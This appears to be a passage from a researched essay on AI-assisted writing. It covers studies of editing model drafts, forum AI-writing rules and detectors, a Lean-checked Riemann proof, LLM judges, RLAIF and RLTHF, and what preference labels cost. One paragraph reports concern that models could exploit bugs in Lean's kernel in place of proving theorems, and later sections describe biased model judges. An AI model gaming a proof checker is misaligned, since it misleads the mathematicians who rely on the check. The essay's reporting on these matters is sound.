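If revision made a model's draft the author's own, the revised draft should resemble the author's other writing. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a study with preregistered hypotheses. Their analysis covers 81 people, who each chose six kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They wrote two pieces alone. For the other four, they listed some details, received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model, and edited it to reflect their own style. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but didn't have to change anything.

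The researchers measured style with LUAR, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. LUAR learned from texts by known authors to give similar lists to texts by the same person. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The researchers compared each draft, before and after editing, with the person's unassisted writing and with other text from the model. They also ran the drafts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and asked people how well each text captured their style.

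The table gives the main results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's own writing, after editing compared with before | +0.55 |
| Similarity to model text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited draft's similarity to the person's own writing, compared with its similarity to model text | −1.43 |
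| Similarity between different people's texts, edited drafts compared with unassisted writing | +1.42 |
| How well people felt the text captured their style, edited drafts compared with unassisted writing | +0.01 |

Editing moved the drafts away from the model's style and towards the editor's own. Each draft moved further towards its editor's style than towards other participants', so editing did more than make the text generically human. Pangram's scores also fell. But the edited drafts remained much closer to the model's style than to their editors'. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a g of 1.43 means that about 92% of the similarities to model text were above the average similarity to the person's own writing. The edited drafts were also more like one another than people's unassisted texts were.

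The participants didn't notice this gap. They felt that their edited drafts captured their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and the correlation between perceived and measured similarity was only 0.24. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed traces of the model's style, or that LUAR may have picked up habits that people don't consider part of their style. The moderators' view depends on the first explanation, and the study can't show which is correct.

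The design may also exaggerate the gap. Each person supplied only two samples of unassisted writing, which could be as short as 150 characters and were for different tasks from the edited drafts. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from differences between tasks, such as writing an apology and writing wedding vows. Participants also had to edit for only two minutes, though they could take longer, whereas LessWrong's 2025 rule called for at least three minutes on a 150-word draft.

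### Objections from authors who revise heavily

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, objected to the 2026 rule soon after the moderators announced it. Nanda often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. The rule's definition, taken literally, seemed to cover several of Nanda's most widely read posts. Nanda complained that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike, however much work the author had put in, and that its label looked like a warning of slop. Nanda would have preferred a tag with several levels.

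A moderator replied that a tag such as "50% AI-written" would do almost nothing to preserve testimony. LessWrong posts often mention experiences, such as being surprised by a result. If a model invents one, "usually no amount of editing will restore meaningful testimony". Nanda answered that an author can cut such sentences, and proposed judging a piece by whether its authors stand by it as much as if they had written it themselves.

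The moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but didn't trust authors to apply it, because too many got it wrong, including well-regarded ones. The moderators still had no objection to Nanda's posts, all four of which had scored 0.0 on the site's AI detector. Authors who had used a model heavily could also ask the moderators to review a post and let them publish it without the label.

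In practice, the two sides are closer than the definition suggests. Both accept that an author can make a model's text their own, but they disagree about whether readers can trust an author who claims to have done so. The studies of meaning and style give the moderators some reason for doubt. They support the claim that authors often overlook a model's influence, but not the stronger claim that revision can't remove it.

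Another complaint is that the rule applies to the wrong thing. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new user called Richard asked for "quality control, not a purity test". One LessWrong commenter cared more about whether a model had supplied an article's facts than whether it had written the sentences, but the rule exempts text that people write themselves using a model's research.

The commenters' main example was a post about solar storms, which the moderators had picked out for readers and whose author had used a model for research. Another user, Jeffrey Heninger, reported showing it to an expert and concluded that most of its plasma physics was wrong. The moderator who had defended the choice then accepted that the post probably contained more errors than it should have, but still thought that the main thesis held up and that blaming the use of a model missed the point. Either way, applying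 a rule about who wrote the words wouldn't have revealed the errors in the physics.

The study by Baumler and colleagues illustrates why style is a poor guide to whether someone has checked a text. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts they edited. One such correction replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", which made a false sentence true but hardly affected its style. Nonstandard edits, some of which may have been typing errors, made drafts measurably more like their editors' own writing. An author can therefore correct every error in an article without improving its style score much, and can also improve that score by adding mistakes.

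### What a label can show

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tried to leave the decision to readers. The first version of *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), set out in May, asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. In July the forum dropped that requirement and began scanning every post with Pangram. Depending on its score, a post now gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label, and authors can dispute the result.

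Disclosure had failed in two ways. Some authors declared AI use when they had used it only for research, or not at all. Others opened low-effort AI posts by claiming that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Anyone can make that claim in a few seconds, and readers can't check it. The forum replaced a statement about review, which authors could fake, with a measurement of wording, which is harder to fake but doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the text.

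Two examples in the forum's own guidance show the difference. In one, an author uses a model to find statistics on laws about gestation crates (small cages for pregnant pigs), checks the sources and cites the figures. In the other, the author does the same without checking the sources. Tremlett and Francis recommend the first and discourage the second. If both authors write their own sentences, the scan should give neither post a label.

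Forum members disagreed about whether this matters. Brad West argued that a rule about who drafts the words exempts people who repeat a model's mistakes in their own prose, yet covers people who have checked and reworked a model's draft many times. Nick Laing replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves, and their votes will sort good posts from bad, but they can't tell whose words they are reading. Laing wants to know that there is no AI between writer and reader. The label is useful to readers who share that wish, even if they can't judge accuracy from it.

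Recent tests of detectors confirm that such labels follow the wording. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, built a detector that reduces a document to an outline of its points and predicts whether a person or a model came up with them. They compared it with Pangram 4 on texts where the ideas and the words had different sources:

| Text | Pangram 4 flags as AI | IdeaLens flags as AI |
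|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it from a person's full outline | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| People wrote it from a model's outline | 8% | 68% |
| People wrote it and a model made minor corrections | 54.6% | 0.5% |

The second row comes from only 50 short stories, and IdeaLens makes more mistakes there than in the other two. Even a perfect version would show only where the ideas came from. In August 2026, Pangram classed a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller readily admitted using AI, and the editor replied that what mattered was whether the piece reflected the author's original argument. Rajendhran and colleagues note that the editor offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. IdeaLens also classed the ideas as AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this isn't direct evidence of how Druckenmiller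 wrote the piece.

Scanning a finished text can't reliably show whether anyone verified it, because a draft that an author has checked and found correct is identical to the same draft unread. Even if a check leads to a correction, such as changing "400 contractors" to "40 contractors", the article might still be labelled "~Entirely AI Written". *MixDetect* (2026) proposes estimating AI editing word by word instead of giving the whole text one score, which could help to locate a correction but not a check that changed nothing.

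A label can still be a fair warning about the average post. The EA Forum's moderators find that fully AI-written posts are overwhelmingly likely to be poor or off-topic, so a reader in a hurry may reasonably skip them. But the label disadvantages authors who check a model's draft thoroughly and keep most of its wording, because they get the same label as people who never read theirs. The quickest way for them to lose it is to spend time rephrasing sentences instead of checking them.

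LessWrong's moderators are considering letting a block also show the prompt and how much a person changed the text afterwards. This would give readers and developers some of the information that a published article leaves out, but it would not show that a person had checked the text if they changed nothing.

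## The view that the check matters, whoever makes it

Labels based on a text's wording can't show whether anyone checked it. So one response is to care less about who wrote or revised the text and more about whether a reliable check has ruled out errors. On this view, a checked text is valuable because readers can rely on it. How far they can rely on it depends on how often the check misses an error and whether they have good reason to believe the check took place. A program or another model could do as well as a person on both counts. Gwern partly accepts this view, allowing that models can select and edit each other's output.

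### A proof that nobody had to read

The strongest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, and had no accompanying paper. Reading it at a line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

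They could do so because Lean proofs are formal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, and if a necessary step fails anywhere, the whole proof fails. An accepted proof guarantees that the theorem, exactly as stated in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

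The guarantee also depends on the kernel having no bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked to. Still, the communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, so that a bug in one was unlikely to recur in the others. Two of them, including Breitner's own, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checks were quick, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

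Readers usually have to take a human reviewer's word that a check took place. Lean largely removes that problem, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files by the time the communities published their notice. Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude Code to run their checks on a proof that Claude had helped to write. Readers don't have to trust Claude's opinion of the proof, because the verdicts came from the proof checkers and Rubinstein published the scripts for others to run.

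### What people still had to confirm

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

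That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ, so it can never equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines that avoided the difficulty of Fermat's claim.

Before Alpöge's release, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that produced it. After the release, volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the 17 million lines proved exactly that. People therefore had to understand only the statement and the definitions it depends on, and the computer could check the rest.

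The part that needs human attention isn't always so small. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is famously long. Just stating the theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions, and the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked.

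A reader can also be misled about what a check covered. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard's Xena post reports that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed so because a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong for about one paper in eight. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a related problem with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. According to three researchers, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the check gives no assurance to someone who reads only the written proof.

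Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide, with help from several models, that tries to explain the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical terms. The guide still relies on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. The proof isn't purely raw output either, since Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards it. But people contributed before the proof existed and by choosing the statement, and nobody needed to review the finished text line by line. That is enough to refute the claim that only human review can make a model's output more valuable.

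### When the checker is another model

Very few texts have a formal statement to check against. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The models read ordinary mathematical prose, as a human referee would, and no kernel guaranteed that their objections were right.

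For a summary or a story, an automatic check is usually a model's judgement of which version is better. This is selection in the terms used so far, because the model doesn't have to compare the text with anything outside it. Lean's success therefore doesn't by itself show that AI feedback works for such texts, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

The best-known early experiment is by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used three tasks that already had human preference labels: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each pair of answers, they asked PaLM 2, a Google model, which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results, because an answer's position tends to affect a model's choice. They then trained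 one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, and used each to train a smaller version of PaLM 2.

People judged the results. The baseline in the table is the same small model before it had learned from any preference labels.

| Task | Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers | Preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
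| Harmless answers | Rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and people who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference. AI labels produced a clearly better result only on harmlessness.

Lee and colleagues also found that the AI labels for summaries matched human labels 78% of the time, while earlier research had found 73–77% agreement between people. This comparison favours the model because the researchers had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and those are presumably easier. The highest agreement between AI and human labels on helpfulness was 69%.

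A weaker judge, the small version of PaLM 2, did almost as well. Its labels for summaries matched human preferences only 63% of the time, yet people preferred the model trained with them to the baseline in 68% of comparisons. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so it can pick up a real preference even when many of them are wrong, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Where model judges match people, and where they don't

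PaLM 2 is long out of date, and newer models judge some kinds of text well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two open models and a group of crowd workers with experts who had rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did. For consistency, the agreement score was 0.65 for one model and −0.35 for the crowd, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On fluency, both models and the crowd agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

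*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a small test in which model judges agreed with human annotators about 77% of the time on a research proposal's likely impact and 72% of the time on its originality.

Creative writing is harder for AI models to judge. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that people had written for the same prompt on Reddit, in which one story had clearly more votes. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Smaller models trained on about 44,000 such pairs reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%, although the same technique helps with mathematics and code.

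*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a wider gap on a test of subjective writing preferences. Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9%, barely above chance, while the best reward model scored 81.8%. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) also found that leading models were close to chance at judging writing quality, and got better results from reward models trained on experts' edits.

Even a reward model trained on people's votes may not help much in choosing among a model's drafts. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the top and bottom story in each batch. Crowd workers preferred the top story only 56.4% of the time. The reward model had been trained on stories by people, and that training apparently transferred poorly to stories by models.

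Some of the failures are systematic. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and a model rate 100 human stories and 100 AI stories from 1 to 5, with authorship hidden. People's average creativity scores were almost the same for both groups, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities. On the human stories, its scores for surprise had almost no relation to people's scores. The study used only one model judge, an open model, so others may be less extreme.

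*LitReview Arena* (2026) found the same tendency in scientific literature reviews, a more practical kind of writing. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a model judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap that size implies that the judge would almost never prefer the human draft. The judge was more reliable on whether a review covered the expected papers, which is closer to checking a list.

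Researchers often call this self-preference, but a model can also favour text by other models. The AI stories in Tutone's study came from five companies' models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. If that's right, a judge choosing among several drafts will tend to pick the most typical one. Repeating this selection would have the effect that Ferbach and colleagues saw with their image classifier, where images it was not meant to favour took up a growing share of the output.

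The length and order of answers also affect model judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), extra words swayed judges that handle both images and text more than the order of the answers did. Showing each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, largely corrects for order. A bias towards typical prose is harder for a developer to correct, and asking the same judge again won't reveal it, because a biased judge can be consistent.

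Agreement with people is an uncertain standard because people disagree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured how much readers agreed about writing quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.41 among readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 0.08 among other college-educated readers. The trained readers strongly preferred human passages to those of a model given only instructions and examples, while the other readers preferred the model's, so a judge could match one group's preferences and still fail to match the other's. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), trained writers also came to prefer the AI passages once the developers had trained a model on a particular author's books.

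### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If a model labels most pairs correctly, a developer could pay people to look only at the rest. The difficulty is finding them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to do it:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task, some principles and a few examples, then labels every pair of answers.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer labelled worse from the score of the one labelled better.
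3. They rank the pairs by this margin. Labels with large margins usually agree with people's, and labels with small or negative ones often don't.
4. They reverse the labels with the most negative margins automatically. People then label pairs from the doubtful region just above these.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which the researchers repeat to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look safe. It leaves out a band of uncertain ones.
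6. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The researchers tried this on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. People labelled 6% of the conversation data and 7% of the summary data. On new pairs, the labels correctly predicted 89.6% of human preferences for conversations, up from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone, and 88.0% for summaries, up from 78.8%.

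They then trained language models on the different sets of labels. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model's answer beat that of a baseline with no preference training.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
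| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A small amount of human labelling could beat a complete set, according to Xu and colleagues, because human labels contain mistakes and biases, many of which their method filters out. If people are right about 84% of the time, as the InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate implied, roughly one pair in six in a complete set is labelled wrongly. A reward model trained on a cleaner selection learns the pattern that most labels share. When it relabels the data, it can change labels where someone clicked on the wrong answer, but also labels that reflect an unusual but sincere preference, so some of what this process removes may be taste rather than error.

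The lead over full human labelling is only two or three percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a group of people, judged the comparisons. Relying on a model judge is a weakness, given how such judges behave. But a simple bias towards AI labels is unlikely to explain the result, because the model trained only on GPT-4o's labels came last in both columns.

The improvement depended on the human labels. Five rounds without them raised the reward model's accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With people labelling 4% of the sample in each round, it reached 87.7%. Having people label randomly chosen examples helped much less, since most of those labels only confirmed what GPT-4o had already got right.

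### Human judgement inside the judge

Defenders of human review can reply that AI feedback is indirect human feedback, because models learned to judge from text that people wrote and, in most cases, from preference labels. This reply has considerable merit. The best judges of creative writing were those trained directly on people's choices, and even the Riemann check relied on a definition that mathematicians had written and vetted. However, the version of PaLM 2 that Lee and colleagues used had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning, so its skill as a judge didn't come from RLHF.

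The larger problem is that this reply is only about where the judge's ability came from. It establishes that people's past judgements were valuable, but not that the next one will be. Once a model has learned that readers prefer a direct answer to an evasive one, another person saying so adds almost nothing. The value of one more human check depends on how often the person would correct the model, and whether the person would be right.

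By that measure human review is still valuable, but some of it adds much more than the rest. In the RLTHF experiment, most of the value came from reviewing a small share of the pairs. An author who picks the draft that any competent model would have picked adds little, like the people who labelled random pairs. Authors are more likely to supply something new when they know what the article is for, or check a figure against a document that the model never opened. But they have no ranked list of doubtful sentences, and they may spend their effort on parts that were already fine.

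A ranked list wouldn't catch every error either, because RLTHF finds labels that don't fit the general pattern. If GPT-4o made the same mistake throughout, the reward model would learn it and give those labels large margins. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample, under 0.1% of the data, of the labels that seem safest. A developer who relies on AI feedback would therefore need people to settle the doubtful cases and occasionally test the ones that seem safe. Better models should leave fewer doubtful cases, but the testing is hard to hand over to another model that may have the same bias, such as the preference for AI prose that Tutone and colleagues found.

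For readers, the value of a model's check also depends on how easily they could repeat it. Gwern objects to raw model output on a forum because readers could get it themselves. The same objection applies when an author publishes a draft because a model said it was good, since a reader can ask a model the same question. The Lean check is different because it needs a powerful computer but gives a result that everyone can share. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

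## What preference labels and careful reviews cost

Companies spend heavily on judgements of model output, which is one reason to think an author's corrections to a model's draft are valuable. People who make similar judgements for free seem to be giving away something worth having. The strength of this argument depends on what companies pay for and what an author's review would cost at the same rates.

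### Hourly pay

AI companies find many of their judges through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors and sell the data they produce. In January 2026, Mercor's job listings offered from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Mercor's website listed average pay of $86 an hour. Its contractors grade a model's attempts at small professional tasks, such as drafting a legal brief, against a detailed list of criteria called a rubric.

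People without a specialism earn less. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, quotes a recruiting email from Mercor that offered "generalists" $40 to $70 an hour and required no qualification. Their job would be to judge whether an answer was correct, followed the instruction and was complete without padding, and to flag the model's confident errors. A conscientious author makes much the same checks on a draft.

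Specialists can earn far more. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Horgan writes that the labelling company Handshake AI offered the mathematician Michael Harris between $185 and $400. The highest figure, $1,000 an hour, comes from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

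Rates like these are poor guides to ordinary pay. *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) collects advertised rates from labelling companies' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, companies' median rates for work in English ranged from $12 to $160 an hour. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying company advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

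These are advertised rates, and a company that advertises $300 may hire very few people at that price. The categories are also broad enough to group surgeons with bookkeepers. Even so, gaps this wide make it hard to identify a going rate for human judgement.

### From an hour's pay to the price of a label

Wages are only part of what a buyer pays for a preference label. Someone has to check the labellers' work, the company that recruited them takes a share, and the buyer throws some of the labels away. A simple formula puts these together:

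price per usable label = (t/60) × w × (1 + q) / ((1 − m) × u)

Here t is the number of minutes a label takes and w is the hourly pay. Quality control adds a fraction q to the wage bill, the vendor keeps a fraction m of the price to cover its other costs and profit, and the buyer uses a fraction u of the labels.

Quality control can take considerable effort. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the work.

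Outsiders know little about the remaining terms. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. The table below therefore assumes that checking adds a quarter to the wage bill, the vendor keeps 40% of the price, and the buyer discards one label in five. Together, these assumptions multiply the wages by about 2.6. The times are also assumed, but the hourly rates come from the listings above, with $55 as the middle of Mercor's range for generalists.

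| Labeller | Minutes per label | Pay per hour | Wages per label | Price per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid English speaker | 2 | $12 | $0.40 | $1.04 |
| Generalist | 3 | $55 | $2.75 | $7.16 |
| Finance expert | 10 | $150 | $25.00 | $65.10 |

The first two rows agree well with Lambert's figures for 2026. He puts one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent, so a human label costs at least a hundred times as much.

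The gap used to be narrower. Lee and colleagues, whose experiments compared human and AI labels for summaries, estimated in 2023 prices that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. To choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, a labeller had to read 304 words on average, and Google Cloud's labelling service charged about 11 cents for every 50 words. For the AI label, they assumed that GPT-4 would read about 830 tokens and write 61, and would do so twice, with the summaries in a different order each time:

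2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057

The estimate of $0.67 for a human label leaves out the cost of training labellers and hiring experts. Since then, AI labels have become at least six times cheaper. Human labels now seem to cost more, but perhaps only because companies now ask harder questions than which summary of a Reddit post is better. Lambert expects the gap to keep growing, because wages stay roughly constant while models get better at judging and cheaper to run.

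### Contracts, waste and the budget for a model

Companies buy labels in bulk, and a lot of what they buy goes unused. Lambert describes a typical small contract, which costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with a delivery each week. In the first weeks, the buyer and the vendor are still working out what the labellers should do, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improving its model.

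A team that is new to the work may not be ready to use the data when it arrives. The deliveries continue anyway, and its labellers spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Postponing is difficult because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a finished model, and he treats this as a normal cost of doing business.

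At $1 to $10 a label, $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. If the buyer uses only half of them, each label used effectively costs twice the contract price.

Estimates for whole models are even less certain. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Lambert calculated that its preference data had cost about $20 million. Within days he cut the figure to about $8 million in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He had confused prompts with turns, the separate exchanges in a conversation, and each of Meta's prompts led to about four turns. The mistake is easy to make because a vendor may charge for a whole conversation or for each judgement within it.

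Lambert put the total cost of Llama 2 at $20–45 million, so by his estimate preference data accounted for 18–40% of it. A year later he wrote in Interconnects that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. He based that estimate on the Llama 2 figures and on rumours, and it covers only the data for the final model. Thomas Scialom, who led the alignment work on Llama 3, said that "100%" of a budget for this kind of data would go to preference labels rather than written example answers.

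### Labels compared with computing power

Some researchers think people's work now costs more than the computing used to train top AI models. In a blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compare the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing costs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The labelling companies' revenue came to about 3.1 times the computing costs.

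The two totals cover different things. The computing total includes only the final training run of each listed model, so it leaves out earlier experiments, the cost of building data centres and all other models. The labelling total includes everything those companies sold, whoever bought it. Much of that wasn't preference labels, since the same companies also sell example answers, rubrics and safety tests. But the total leaves out smaller vendors, the AI companies' own staff and the feedback that users give for free.

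The computing figures probably have the larger gaps, so the ratio likely overstates how much companies spend on people relative to machines. It still supports the more modest claim that human data as a whole was a major expense in 2024, on at least the same scale as the final training runs of the best-known models. But it offers little evidence about the cost of preference labels in particular. Lambert estimated that for Llama 2 they cost less than everything else put together.

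Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure almost certainly doesn't describe the industry's total spending. They attribute most of the growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million faster than any previous company's. But Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, so Mercor's growth could not have multiplied the total by 88. The figure may be an average of separate growth rates, which one small, fast-growing company can dominate.

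Zhu and Kang's other evidence comes from two models whose developers published both the computing cost and the amount of data. They assume that each item would cost $100 if a person produced it. The table adds the results for $10 and $1, the ends of the range Lambert gives for most preference labels. The number in brackets is the data cost divided by the computing cost.

| Model | Computing cost | Items | At $100 each | At $10 each | At $1 each |
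|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $14 million (28) | $1.4 million (2.8) | $140,000 (0.28) |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 (167) | $6,000 (17) | $600 (1.7) |

A reasonable price depends on the kind of item. A price of $100 is reasonable for work like Katya's, where one task takes hours, but far too high for a three-minute comparison of two answers. At $1 an item, MiniMax's data would have cost less than its computing. These figures also don't show what MiniMax spent. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that a model might have produced the data, which would have been much cheaper.

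### The cost of reviewing a 1,000-word draft

Authors don't bill for their reviews, but their time can be priced at the same hourly rates. LessWrong's 2025 rule called for at least a minute per 50 words, or at least 20 minutes for a 1,000-word draft. Twenty minutes would cost about $7 at $20 an hour, towards the low end of the advertised rates, and about $28 at $85 an hour, close to Mercor's average.

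For $7, a developer could buy seven human labels at $1 each or at least 700 AI labels, but no human labels at $10 each. For $28, it could buy 28 human labels at $1 each, two at $10 each, or at least 2,800 AI labels.

These figures make the review look cheaper than it is relative to a label, because $7 and $28 cover only wages, while the price of a label also includes checking, the vendor's share and waste. With these costs added as in the earlier table, a company would pay a vendor roughly $17 to $74 for the review. The 20-minute review takes as long as about seven preference comparisons at three minutes each.

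LessWrong's minute per 50 words is also a minimum. If the draft contains 20 claims that need a source, and each takes three minutes to trace, the checking alone takes an hour, or $20 to $85 in wages. Much of the difference in cost between a label and a careful review comes from this slow verification. At the Google Cloud prices that Lee and colleagues used, 11 cents for every 50 words, a customer could have had the whole draft read and classified for about $2.20. But that price could only pay for quick reading, because a labeller who spent a full minute on every 50 words would have brought in less than $7 an hour, even before Google took its share.

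### Why the cost isn't the value

These sums depend on the reviewer's time and pay, not on what the review is worth, so they stay the same even if the review turns out to be useless. Twenty minutes of a reviewer's time costs the same whether they find ten errors or none. Lambert's discarded batches cost their buyers money and improved nothing. A civil rights attorney who charges $400 an hour to check a recipe doesn't improve it more than a competent cook would.

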